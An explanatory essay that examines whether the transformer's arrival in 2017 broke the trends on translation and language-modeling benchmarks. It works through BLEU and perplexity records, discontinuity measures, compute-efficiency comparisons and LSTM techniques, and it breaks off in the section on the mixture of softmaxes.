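# How the transformer's arrival registered in language-modeling and NLP benchmark trends

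## The benchmarks, the transformer, and what a trend break would look like

The transformer is a neural-network architecture for processing sequences, especially sequences of words. Researchers at Google published it in June 2017 as a system for machine translation. Over the next two years, it replaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM), then the leading architecture for language, in most of the prominent work. Researchers tested both architectures on the same benchmarks, the public tests they use to compare systems, so scores can be tracked from before the transformer to after it. People who have looked at those scores disagree about whether the trend broke or continued much as before.

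The disagreement belongs to a wider argument about how abruptly AI will advance, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) had in an online chat. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had written in an earlier essay that AI applications so far owed relatively little to key insights, which would mean that progress comes from many modest improvements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects sharper changes, went through the essay line by line and responded to this claim, "Transformers as the key to text prediction?" His broader point was that results can jump even when ideas develop gradually, as he thought had happened with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which in his view added very little new technique and still broke the trend in playing strength. A common rejoinder is that scores on Penn Treebank, an older language benchmark, improved about as fast before the transformer as after it.

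Christiano does expect some jumps, mostly in areas where few people have spent much money, and he expects them to become rare as investment rises. Language modeling in 2017 was an intermediate case, with many research groups competing for the same records on budgets that look tiny now. A clear break in its trend would count against the gradual view, though less than a break in a mature industry would.

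### Loss, perplexity and bits per character

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or character, given the text before it. Researchers test it on text it has not trained on, revealing the text piece by piece and recording the probability the model assigned to each word or character that came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per word. Character-level benchmarks use bits per character, which is the loss per character in base-2 logarithms.

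Suppose a text continues with "the storm passed", and a model gives the three words, in turn, probabilities of 0.1, 0.004 and 0.02. The negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 5.52 and 3.91, and their average, 3.91, is the loss in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity, here 50, which is equivalent to guessing uniformly among 50 words. Dividing the loss by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts it to 5.64 bits per word, or 16.9 bits for the phrase. The phrase has 17 characters, counting a space after each word, so the loss is about 1.0 bit per character.

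NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, a public list of published scores, gives a common but incomplete definition of perplexity as the average log-probability per word, which is the loss without its minus sign. Its tables actually report the exponential of the loss. A fall in perplexity from 100 to 50 and a fall from 40 to 20 both lower the loss by 0.69 nats, but on a plot of raw perplexity the first looks two and a half times as large.

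No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable from what precedes it. Each benchmark has a lowest achievable loss, but nobody knows exactly what it is.

### Recurrence and self-attention

An LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes a text one token (a word, piece of a word or character) at a time and keeps a running summary of the text so far. The summary after token t is h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), where h_{t−1} is the previous summary and x_t is the new token. Simpler recurrent networks lose information quickly as they overwrite the summary. The LSTM adds a memory controlled by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every step to set how much old memory to keep and how much new information to write. If the gate on old memory stays near 1, the memory can preserve the fact that a sentence has a plural subject until the verb arrives.

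The chain of updates is slow to compute because the network cannot compute its summary after token 500 until it has the one after token 499. Each layer therefore needs 500 sequential steps to process a 500-token passage, however many processors are available. Long distances between tokens are also a problem, because anything the network retains about the first token when it predicts the 501st must have lasted through 499 further updates to a fixed-size memory.

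The transformer has no running summary. In each layer, every position produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer takes the dot product of the query at position i with the key at each position j up to and including i, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. The output at position i is the sum of the values under those weights:

o_i = Σ_{j≤i} a_ij v_j, where a_ij is proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d)

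and d is the length of the query and key vectors. This operation is self-attention. It connects the 500th token to the first in a single step. And since the whole training text is on hand from the start, the network can compute all 500 positions at the same time, as large matrix multiplications of the kind that graphics processors do well. The parallelism applies to training only; when a transformer writes new text it still produces one token after another.

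The number of comparisons in self-attention grows with the square of the passage length, so a basic transformer language model works within a fixed window, often a few hundred tokens in the early systems, and has no access to anything before it. An LSTM has no such hard limit, though it may retain little of the distant text.

Parallel training and direct access to distant words would affect benchmark scores differently. Direct access should help as soon as someone tests a transformer, but only where the test text has long-range context to exploit. Parallel training does not improve the score of a model whose size and training are fixed, but it lets a group train a larger model on more text in the same number of days. The resulting gains would arrive over several years, as groups built the larger models.

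### The benchmarks

Five of the seven benchmarks in the table test language modeling. WMT 2014 tests translation and is usually scored with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much the word sequences in a machine translation overlap with those in human reference translations. GLUE, from 2018, averages scores on nine English sentence-understanding tasks. Higher scores are better on these two benchmarks.

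| Benchmark | Size | Unit | What it measures | Long context available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2014 | About 4.5 million sentence pairs (English–German); about 36 million (English–French) | BLEU | Translation of news text | No, single sentences |
| Penn Treebank | 929,000 training words; vocabulary of 10,000 | Perplexity | Next-word prediction in newspaper text | Yes, in a very small corpus |
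| WikiText-103 | About 103 million training words; vocabulary of 267,735 | Perplexity | Next-word prediction in Wikipedia articles | Yes, whole articles |
| One Billion Word | 829 million words; vocabulary of 793,471 | Perplexity | Next-word prediction in news text | No, shuffled sentences |
| enwik8 | 100 million bytes | Bits per character | Next-character prediction in Wikipedia text with its markup | Yes |
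| text8 | 100 million characters | Bits per character | Next-character prediction in Wikipedia text reduced to 26 letters and spaces | Yes |
| GLUE | Nine tasks, with hundreds to hundreds of thousands of training examples each | Average score | Judgments about sentences and sentence pairs | No, short inputs |

Scores from different rows are not comparable, even when the unit is the same. According to NLP-progress, the standard version of Penn Treebank has no capital letters and almost no punctuation, replaces every number with N, and keeps only the 10,000 most frequent words, with a single "unknown" symbol for the rest. A model gets full credit for correctly predicting that symbol. One Billion Word has a vocabulary nearly eighty times as large, but its sentences are shuffled, so a model has no context from before the current sentence. This removes most of the advantage that direct access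 to distant words could bring.

The record on a benchmark is the best score published by a given date. Some records come from averaging the predictions of several models, and others use dynamic evaluation, in which the model keeps updating its weights on test text it has already predicted. Comparing one year's ensemble of LSTMs with the next year's single transformer therefore does not isolate the effect of architecture, and the apparent size of a break can depend on which entries an analyst includes.

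### Level jumps and slope changes

A level jump is a one-time gain beyond what the earlier trend predicted, and a slope change is a lasting change in the rate of improvement. Write y for the score, on some scale where up is better, and suppose that before a date T the records follow a line, y = a + bt. A trend break at T then adds two terms:

y = a + bt + J + c(t − T)

J is the jump in level and c is the change in slope. If only J is nonzero, progress continues at its old pace from a better level. If only c is nonzero, there is no immediate jump, but the new trend line diverges from the old one over time.

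History has clear cases of the second kind. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of technological trends, records that the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the printing press. The highest known temperature of superconduction rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a new family of materials arrived in the 1980s, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes superconductors as a case where the new technology brought a new rate of progress more than a jump. A jump and a new rate can also occur together. In 1956 a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of trend, and the record's growth then increased from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year.

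A change in slope is harder to detect in a short record than a jump in level. If the loss on a benchmark had been falling by 0.1 nats a year and the rate doubled, the loss after two years would be only 0.2 nats below the old trend line. A one-time drop of 0.2 nats would have led to the same point, and an analyst would need several results from in between to distinguish the two.

### Years ahead of trend

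AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how to measure the size of a jump. An analyst decides what the earlier trend was, calculates its yearly rate, counts how many years of progress at that rate the new result represents, and subtracts the years that actually passed. If a metric stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800, the new result represents 100 years of progress in 5, which puts it 95 years ahead. Because elapsed years are subtracted, a long pause followed by a catch-up does not count as a jump. AI Impacts calculates the rate as the average between the first and last points of the earlier trend, without fitting a line, and requires at least two earlier points. It calls anything more than ten years ahead a moderate discontinuity and anything more than a hundred a large one. A researcher then judges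 whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure from it to be meaningful.

On a hypothetical benchmark, the record perplexity is 100 in 2013, 85 in 2014 and 80 in 2015, and a new architecture reaches 50 in 2016. From 2013 to 2015 the record falls by an average of 10 points a year. The new result lowers it by 30 points, which is three years of progress in one year, so it is two years ahead of trend. But an analyst who considered the 2013 score an outlier and started from 2014 would find a rate of 5 points a year, and the same result would be five years ahead.

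The scale matters as much as the starting year. Raw perplexity is a poor choice for a straight line, since the line sooner or later crosses zero. The logarithm of perplexity, which is just the loss, treats equal percentage reductions as equal progress. A further option starts from the irreducible floor: if each year removes a constant fraction of the loss that remains above the floor, the quantity that moves in a straight line is the logarithm of that excess. (Subtracting the floor without then taking the logarithm changes nothing, since it shifts every point by the same amount.) With the trend running from 2013, the invented series gives these answers:

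| Scale | Earlier progress per year | Progress in the new result | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw perplexity | 10 points | 30 points | 2.0 |
| Log perplexity (the loss) | 0.112 | 0.470 | 3.2 |
| Log of loss above a floor at perplexity 20 | 0.075 | 0.414 | 4.5 |
| Log of loss above a floor at perplexity 46 | 0.169 | 1.893 | 10.2 |

Estimates of the new architecture's lead range from two to ten years, all based on the same four scores. The last two rows differ only in the guessed value of the floor, which nobody has observed.

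Real cases show the same sensitivity to the choice of curve. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labeling contest in 2012, is a standard example of a breakthrough. It mislabeled 16.4% of images, when no earlier entrant had got below 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three years ahead of the earlier trend on the raw error rate, four on the logarithm of the error and six on its reciprocal. The contest had run for only two years before that, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". The choice of curve can matter even more with longer records. Grace reports that the steamship *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes grew linearly or exponentially. It was 11 to 13 years ahead if they followed a hyperbola, which seems to fit the naval data better.

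An analyst who knows the outcome can also pick a scale that suits it. In a later part of the 2021 debate, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. Christiano first measured its strength in handicap stones and estimated that it was about six years ahead of schedule. Using Elo points, the usual rating for competitive games, he got about eleven years, which he adjusted to roughly ten. Yudkowsky objected that someone looking back can always look for a metric that makes the past seem predictable. Christiano replied that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. That is a fair defense of the graph, but it does not settle which unit to use. For language models, loss is a reasonable default because training directly minimizes it and researchers adopted it long before there was any debate about transformers.

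AI Impacts built its thresholds of ten and a hundred years for trends such as building heights, some of which run for centuries or millennia. On the invented benchmark's raw scale, a ten-year lead is impossible because it would require a drop of 110 points from a record of 80. Even a model that predicted every word with certainty, at a perplexity of 1, would be only 6.9 years ahead. On the log scale, a ten-year lead is possible but would require a fall from 80 to about 23 in a single year. A hundred-year lead is impossible, because perfect prediction would be only about 38 years ahead. Real benchmarks also have short histories. WikiText-103 dates from 2016, which leaves less than a year of records before the transformer, and GLUE appeared only after it.

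So if a language benchmark shows no "discontinuity" in the AI Impacts sense, that is weak evidence of smooth progress. AlexNet also falls short of the ten-year threshold. The number of years ahead is still worth computing and reporting with its scale and starting date, but on a record this short, earlier gains are a better comparison than a fixed threshold. In the invented series, the record improved by 15 points, then by 5, and then by 30 with the new architecture. The last gain is twice the largest previous yearly gain, but with only two previous years to compare, that is not much more than suggestive. Pooling many models into one statistical test is a way to get more data.

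## Translation scores on WMT 2014

The organizers of an annual machine-translation workshop released WMT 2014, which includes training text and a test set of news sentences. Its English–German and English–French tasks became the usual tests for neural translation, and Google's researchers used them to evaluate the transformer when they introduced it. The BLEU scores below are from the test set unless otherwise noted.

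Neural translation systems of the period used an encoder to turn the source sentence into vectors and a decoder to generate the translation from them one token at a time. In the first sequence-to-sequence models, from 2014, both were recurrent networks, and the decoder worked from a fixed-size summary of the source sentence. Researchers soon added attention, which lets the decoder use every source position when generating each token. On English–German, *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) reports that a basic form of attention added 2.8 BLEU and that a version focusing on a few source words at a time added another 0.9.

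So attention was already standard in translation by 2017. The transformer kept it and replaced the recurrent networks around it with self-attention.

### The record up to June 2017

An ensemble of eight models from the 2015 attention work set an English–German record of 23.0. *Look-ahead Attention for Generation in Neural Machine Translation* (2017) lists a single model from the 2015 group at 19.00 and a 16-layer LSTM from June 2016 at 20.60. The group that built the LSTM called its English–French system Deep-Att.

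Four more systems followed within a year. GNMT, Google's translation system of September 2016, had eight LSTM layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder. A month later, ByteNet replaced recurrence with convolutions, which combine each position with its neighbors and can process all positions of a training sentence at once. In January 2017, a Google group that included Noam Shazeer, later a co-author of the transformer paper, published a mixture-of-experts model (MoE). It added many subnetworks to an LSTM system and activated only a few for each token. ConvS2S, another convolutional system, came out in May 2017.

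The transformer appeared a month later. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) trained a base model with 65 million parameters in 12 hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs), and a big model with 213 million parameters in three and a half days. They also estimated the training compute of each earlier system in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a computer performs.

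| System | Published | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | English–German compute (10¹⁸ FLOP) | English–French compute (10¹⁸ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Single models* | | | | | |
| Deep-Att | June 2016 | – | 39.2 | – | 100 |
| GNMT | Sept. 2016 | 24.6 | 39.92 | 23 | 140 |
| ByteNet | Oct. 2016 | 23.75 | – | – | – |
| MoE | Jan. 2017 | 26.03 | 40.56 | 20 | 120 |
| ConvS2S | May 2017 | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 | 150 |
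| Transformer, base | June 2017 | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | June 2017 | 28.4 | 41.8 (first 41.0) | 23 | 23 |
| *Ensembles* | | | | | |
| Deep-Att | June 2016 | – | 40.4 | – | 800 |
| GNMT | Sept. 2016 | 26.30 | 41.16 | 180 | 1,100 |
| ConvS2S | May 2017 | 26.36 | 41.29 | 77 | 1,200 |

On English–German, the big transformer beat the best earlier single model by 2.4 BLEU and the best earlier ensemble by 2.0. The base model also beat every earlier ensemble.

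The English–French result is less clear, partly because the paper exists in several versions. The conference version by Vaswani and colleagues gives the big model 41.0. The final revision gives 41.8 in its abstract and results table, although a sentence in the body still says 41.0. A score of 41.0 was the single-model record but was lower than those of two ensembles, whereas 41.8 was the highest overall. The proceedings' metadata contains another abstract, probably from an earlier draft, in which a model with 165 million parameters scores 27.5 on English–German and 41.1 on English–French. If so, the German score rose by 0.9 before publication without a change of architecture family.

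### How far ahead of trend

The table below applies AI Impacts' yardstick to each language pair. The leads are in months because none of them reaches a full year.

| Records counted | Earlier trend | Pace (BLEU per year) | Transformer's gain | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, single models | 19.00 (Aug. 2015) to 26.03 (Jan. 2017) | 5.0 | 2.37 | Under 1 month |
| English–German, with ensembles | 23.0 (Aug. 2015) to 26.36 (May 2017) | 1.9 | 2.04 | Almost 12 months |
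| English–French, single models | 39.2 (June 2016) to 40.56 (Jan. 2017) | 2.3 | 1.24 | 1 month |
| English–French, with ensembles | 40.4 (June 2016) to 41.29 (May 2017) | 1.0 | 0.51 | 5 months |

Among single models, the transformer was about on trend. In German, it was two months behind if the series starts at the 16-layer LSTM of June 2016, and a month or two ahead if the series starts at GNMT. The French rows date the revised score of 41.8 to June 2017, which favors the transformer because early versions of the paper had 41.0. With 41.0, the transformer is nearly three months behind the single-model trend and sets no record if ensembles are counted.

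The German trend was very steep, though. Neural translation was new, and the single-model record had risen seven points in 17 months. GNMT alone had improved on the 16-layer LSTM by 4.0 points in three months, a larger gain than the transformer's. A result could therefore be on the trend and still be a big advance. The trend is evidence that big advances were arriving often, which is roughly what someone who expects gradual progress would predict for a young field with several well-funded groups. It is weak evidence about what would have happened without the transformer, because nobody knows how much longer recurrent and convolutional systems could have kept gaining five points a year.

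Including ensembles makes the transformer look more exceptional, because a single model was overtaking ensembles of eight models. Ensemble scores had also risen more slowly, because they started higher in 2015. I would not put much weight on the twelve-month lead, because the trend behind it depends heavily on the one ensemble from 2015.

### The compute saving

Vaswani and colleagues estimated training compute by multiplying training time, the number of GPUs and an estimate of each GPU's sustained speed. For the base transformer, that is 43,200 seconds × 8 GPUs × 9.5 trillion operations a second, or 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. This method measures machine time adjusted for chip speed, not the arithmetic a model performs, so any time a processor spends waiting for a recurrent network's previous step to finish counts as compute. The estimates therefore include the benefit of parallel training.

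Dividing an earlier system's compute by the transformer's gives a saving, and the choice of systems changes it a great deal:

| Comparison | English–German | English–French |
|---|---|---|
| Base transformer against the best single model (MoE) | 6.1 times | None; lower score |
| Base transformer against the best ensemble (ConvS2S) | 23 times | None; lower score |
| Big transformer against the best single model (MoE) | 0.9 times | 5.2 times |
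| Big transformer against the best ensemble (ConvS2S) | 3.3 times | 52 times |

In the 2021 debate, Christiano read the original transformer paper as showing that the model needed about 100 times less compute for German and 10 times less for French. He said this surprised him and counted against his view, which held that within a few years even a fourfold gain from one clever idea should be very surprising. Yudkowsky, whose side the figures favored, suggested that someone check them. A reader of the debate did so with the same compute estimates and got results ranging from no speedup to a speedup of more than 300 times.

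Much of that range comes from ensembles. In these estimates an ensemble takes about eight times as much compute as a single model and adds only 0.8 to 1.7 BLEU, so a comparison with ensembles exaggerates the transformer's efficiency. Measured in BLEU per FLOP, the transformer's apparent gain is about ten times smaller against single models than against ensembles. But BLEU per FLOP is a poor measure too, because each additional point of BLEU takes more compute than the last. By that measure the base transformer is about six times better than the big one, even though the big one produces better translations.

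Marginal returns can be estimated by dividing each system's BLEU gain by the extra compute it used. On German, going from the base transformer to the big one adds 1.1 BLEU for 2.0 × 10¹⁹ more FLOP, while going from one GNMT model to an ensemble adds 1.7 BLEU for 1.6 × 10²⁰ more. The transformer therefore gains about five times as much per extra operation. On French, using the revised score, it gains about 145 times as much as GNMT and 240 times as much as ConvS2S.

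The French figures are so large partly because the base transformer did badly on French. It trained for the same 12 hours as on German, on a corpus eight times the size, which left the big model a lot of room to improve. The older French systems had also already used far more compute, so each additional operation improved their scores less. Measuring the gain per tenfold increase in compute avoids some of this distortion. On German, the transformer then gains 1.3 BLEU, the same as ConvS2S and less than GNMT's 1.9. None of these calculations compares equivalent changes, since the transformer was made larger while the other systems combined several models.

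Comparisons between single models are the easiest to defend. The base transformer beat MoE on German with a sixth of the compute, and the big transformer beat it on French with about a fifth. Both scored more than a BLEU point higher, so they would probably have needed even less compute to match MoE's scores. For language modeling, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the transformer brought a similar gain in compute efficiency, about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress.

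*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measures how much training compute later systems needed to match an earlier system's translation quality. The 2014 sequence-to-sequence model took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train on English–French. Three years later, the base transformer matched it after about 20% of its own training run, using 6.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 61 times less compute. The transformer also matched GNMT, which was a year older, with about nine times less compute.

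The 61-fold figure measures three years of progress in translation well, but it overstates the transformer's contribution because those years also brought attention, better ways of splitting words into pieces, and better training methods. The nine-fold figure uses a later baseline, GNMT, but it still includes everything else that changed in the following year.

A figure of this kind also depends on how long the older system trained. Hernandez and Brown illustrate this with AlexNet, for which they found a 44-fold saving over seven years. AlexNet came within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. Had its developers stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. If the 2014 translation model also spent the last part of its training on a similarly small gain, the 61-fold figure is too high.

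### How much of the gain was architecture

The transformer paper introduced a training recipe along with the architecture, and parts of that recipe mattered a lot. In Vaswani and colleagues' experiments on the German development set, the base model scored 25.8. It scored 24.6 without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to limit overfitting, and 25.3 without label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less than certain of the right word. The transformer also runs several attention operations, or heads, side by side in each layer. Using a single head with the same amount of computation lowered the score by 0.9 points, less than removing dropout did.

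An older architecture might have scored much better with the same techniques. In April 2018, ten months after the transformer appeared, Chen, Firat and colleagues tested this at Google in *The Best of Both Worlds*. Two of them, Llion Jones and Niki Parmar, had also worked on the transformer. They built RNMT+ from GNMT, keeping its LSTMs. The RNMT+ encoder has six layers that read the sentence in both directions, where GNMT had one, and its decoder has eight LSTM layers. From the transformer they took multi-head attention and layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a network to keep training stable. They also added dropout, label smoothing and a learning rate that rises at the start of training and falls later. All the GPUs updated the model in step, whereas GNMT's had updated it independently.

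"The Best of Both Worlds" (Chen et al., 2018) trained RNMT+, ConvS2S and both sizes of transformer in one software framework on identically prepared data. For GNMT, it used the published scores for the model without its final reinforcement-learning stage. The GPU-hours below are the paper's training times multiplied by the number of GPUs, which was 32 for RNMT+ and ConvS2S and 16 for the transformers.

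| Model | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | German GPU-hours | French GPU-hours | Billion FLOP per forward pass | Examples per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.67 | 38.95 | – | – | – | – |
| ConvS2S | 25.01 | 39.49 | 640 | 14,016 | 15.7 | 80 |
| Transformer, base | 27.26 | 39.43 | 272 | 1,440 | 6.2 | 160 |
| Transformer, big | 27.94 | 40.73 | 768 | 1,920 | 31.2 | 50 |
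| RNMT+ | 28.49 | 41.00 | 1,280 | 3,840 | 28.1 | 30 |

RNMT+ beat the big transformer by 0.55 BLEU on German and 0.27 on French. These margins are small, and the paper's error bars measure fluctuation within a training run, so they give little indication of whether a second run would produce the same order. RNMT+'s lead over GNMT is much more convincing, at 3.8 points on German, which is more than the transformer's lead over GNMT. Since RNMT+ and GNMT are both recurrent, recurrence was evidently not what had kept the older scores low.

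The big transformer scored 27.94 on German in Chen and colleagues' tests, below the 28.4 reported in the original paper. One likely reason is that Vaswani and colleagues averaged the parameters from the last 20 saved copies of the big model, while Chen and colleagues deliberately did not. RNMT+ beats the originally published 28.4 on German by less than a tenth of a point and is 0.8 points behind the revised 41.8 on French.

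RNMT+ took more GPU-hours to train than the big transformer, 1.7 times as many on German and twice as many on French. It performs about 10% fewer operations on a sentence pair of standard length, but each GPU processed only 30 examples a second, against the transformer's 50, so Chen and colleagues used more GPUs. On this evidence, the transformer's lasting advantage in translation was its fuller use of each processor, which matters more as models grow. At the scale of 2018, a group with enough GPUs could still get equal or better translations from an LSTM.

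Some of the most useful parts of RNMT+ came from the transformer, so RNMT+ does not show that the transformer was unnecessary. Someone who sees a trend break can say that the older architecture caught up only with parts taken from the transformer. Christiano replied in the 2021 debate that the transformer had itself borrowed heavily, and that its history is a lot like taking "the LSTM out of the LSTM with attention". Both descriptions fit the scores. Chen and colleagues got their best results from hybrids, which combined parts of RNMT+ and the transformer and beat RNMT+ on both language pairs.

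*Simplifying Neural Machine Translation with Addition-Subtraction Twin-Gated Recurrent Networks* (2018) reports 38.59 BLEU on English–French for a GNMT-style recurrent network with simplified gates, trained on 12 million of the 36 million sentence pairs. That is 0.49 above the original base transformer, but the result is weaker than it looks because the base transformer had trained for only 96 GPU-hours. Chen and colleagues' larger version, trained for 1,440 GPU-hours, reached 39.43.

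Scores for nominally identical transformers could differ by about a point. In *Accelerating Neural Transformer via an Average Attention Network* (2018), a model with the base transformer's dimensions, trained on a single consumer GPU, scored 26.37 on German, against 27.3 in the original paper. The lower score is level with the ConvS2S ensemble and only 0.3 above MoE. Chen and colleagues' 27.26 makes the original score credible, but a group without Google's code and hardware might have seen a much smaller improvement when it first tried the architecture.

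Better training then raised the transformer's scores. In 2018 another group kept the architecture but used lower-precision arithmetic and much larger batches, so each update of the model used more text. With careful tuning, this made training nearly five times as fast on one eight-GPU machine. On 128 GPUs the group reached 29.3 on German in 85 minutes and 43.2 on French in eight and a half hours. Adding a large outside corpus raised the German score to 29.8.

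Roughly a year after the transformer's 2017 results, these scores are higher by 0.9 points on German and 1.4 on French without the outside corpus. Before the transformer, single-model records had been rising by 5.0 points a year on German and 2.3 on French. Progress on WMT 2014 therefore slowed after the transformer arrived, at least in BLEU points.

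## Penn Treebank and the well-tuned LSTM

A reader of the 2021 debate gave the fullest version of the argument from Penn Treebank in a comment. The reader wrote that scores had improved fairly smoothly since at least 2014 and kept improving at about the same rate through late 2017 and 2018, when the first transformers were coming out. The reader acknowledged that progress might have sped up after 2017, though this would be hard to see in the public data, which went back only to about 2013.

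Progress on Penn Treebank was smooth until late 2017 and slowed in 2018. Neither trend tells us much about the transformer, because hardly anyone had published a transformer score on the benchmark by then. OpenCodePapers, a public list of dated benchmark results, has none before Transformer-XL in January 2019. The earlier results come from recurrent networks, mostly LSTMs.

### The record from 2014 to 2019

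The table gives test perplexities for single models. The "fixed weights" column covers models that trained only on Penn Treebank and did not adapt during the test. Other columns give scores for models that used dynamic evaluation or a cache, and for models that trained on outside text. Dynamic evaluation and caches both raise the probability of recently seen words. A recurrent highway network performs several processing steps between one word and the next, and the NAS cell is a recurrent unit designed by automated search.

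| Published | System | Fixed weights | Cache or dynamic evaluation | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2014 | Large LSTM | 78.4 | – | – |
| Dec. 2015 | LSTM with variational dropout | 75.2 | – | – |
| July 2016 | Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | – | – |
| Nov. 2016 | NAS cell, 54 million parameters | 62.4 | – | – |
| July 2017 | Retuned LSTM | 58.3 | – | – |
| Aug. 2017 | AWD-LSTM | 57.3 | 52.8 (cache); 51.1 (dynamic, Sept.) | – |
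| Nov. 2017 | AWD-LSTM with mixture of softmaxes | 54.4 | 47.7 | – |
| Aug. 2018 | AWD-LSTM with direct output connection | 52.4 | – | – |
| Jan. 2019 | Transformer-XL | 54.5 | – | – |
| Feb. 2019 | GPT-2 | – | – | 35.8 |
| April 2019 | BERT-Large-CAS | – | – | 31.3 |
| Sept. 2019 | Mogrifier LSTM | 50.1 | 44.8 | – |

On Penn Treebank, Transformer-XL, a transformer that can draw on text from before its current window, was level with an LSTM from 14 months earlier and 2.1 perplexity points behind one from August 2018. Later in 2019, the Mogrifier LSTM beat it by 4.4 points with the same number of parameters, 24 million.

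The fixed-weights record improved at these rates:

| Period | Record perplexity | Points per year | Fall in loss per year (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2014 to Nov. 2016 | 78.4 to 62.4 | 7.4 | 0.11 |
| Nov. 2016 to Nov. 2017 | 62.4 to 54.4 | 7.9 | 0.13 |
| Nov. 2017 to Sept. 2019 | 54.4 to 50.1 | 2.4 | 0.05 |

So the slope did change, with progress slowing down. The record with dynamic evaluation also fell slowly in the last period, by about 0.03 nats a year. LSTMs may have been approaching the lowest loss achievable from this corpus alone, or researchers may have moved on to larger benchmarks. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

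Including outside data gives a very different trend. With all the columns merged, the record loss fell by 0.16 nats a year up to November 2017 and by 0.29 nats a year from then until April 2019. The end point is BERT-Large-CAS, which adapts a pretrained transformer and is the only entry marked as using extra data in *Language Modelling on Penn Treebank (Word Level)*, a list of validation scores. The acceleration came after the period the reader described, and it mixes the effect of the transformer with that of pretraining on far more text.

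Leaderboards can also show a break that never happened. OpenCodePapers dates an LSTM system called GL-LWGC to August 2017, although the system uses the mixture of softmaxes, which came out that November. The list probably pairs the date of the paper's first version with a score from a later revision. The list of validation scores uses the same date, and its record falls from 67.9 to 46.6 within August 2017 and then doesn't change until April 2019. A reader with only that chart would see a large improvement two months after the transformer paper, but LSTMs produced all of it.

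### What lowered the perplexity

Most of the techniques behind these scores either limited overfitting or changed the way the model turns its internal state into word probabilities.

Weight tying is the simplest of these techniques. A language model has an input table, which converts each word into a vector, and an output table, which it uses to score every candidate for the next word. Weight tying uses one table for both, which saves four million parameters when there are 10,000 words and 400 numbers per word. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, found that separating the tables made their best LSTMs worse by 4.9 and 5.6 points at two model sizes.

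*Explicit Word Density Estimation for Language Modelling* (2024) explains that ordinary dropout switches off a new random set of units at every word, which disrupts a recurrent network's ability to retain information over long stretches. Variational dropout keeps the same random set for the whole passage. Without it, the score of Melis and colleagues' four-layer LSTM worsened from 58.3 to 64.5.

Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, randomly removed connections instead of units. At each step, an LSTM multiplies its summary of the preceding text by a matrix of recurrent weights. Their method, weight dropping, sets some entries of that matrix to zero before the network reads a passage and keeps them at zero throughout. Because the code for the LSTM step does not change, researchers could keep using Nvidia's optimized implementation, which can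 be many times faster, according to *Low-Resource Language Modelling of South African Languages* (2021).

Merity and colleagues also changed the training algorithm. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly moves the parameters θ a small step against a noisy estimate of the gradient, g:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − γ_k g_k

where γ_k is the step size. The finished model is whatever θ happens to be after the last step K. Near the end, the parameters bounce around a good solution because each estimate comes from a small batch of text. Averaged SGD smooths this out by returning the mean of all the values from some step T onwards:

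θ̄ = (θ_T + … + θ_K) / (K − T + 1)

If averaging starts too early in training, the average includes poor early parameters. Merity and colleagues start averaging automatically once the validation score has failed to improve for several checks. The name AWD-LSTM refers to averaged SGD and weight dropping. The model reached a perplexity of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank test set and 60.0 on the validation set.

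Researchers often then resumed training with different averaging settings, as *FRAGE* (2018) describes. For the mixture of softmaxes, NLP-progress lists 55.97 before this second stage and 54.44 after it. Transformer-XL's 54.52 is therefore 1.5 points ahead of that LSTM before the second stage and level with it afterward.

The mixture of softmaxes addresses a limit on the range of predictions a model can express. Let h be the vector of length d that a model computes from the context c, and let w_x be the output vector for word x. The usual softmax output gives

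log P(x | c) = h · w_x − log Z(c)

where Z(c) makes the probabilities sum to one. Now imagine a huge table of these log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each word. The first term is the product of two matrices that meet in a dimension of size d, so its rank is at most d, and the second term can raise the rank by only one. With a vocabulary of 10,000 and a d of a few hundred, predictions can vary from context to context in only a few hundred independent ways. Natural language may need more. This is the softmax bottleneck.

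Making d larger would loosen the limit, but it would also add parameters and encourage overfitting. The mixture instead computes several softmax distributions from the same context and takes a weighted average:

P(x | c) = Σ_k π_k(c) P_k(x | c)

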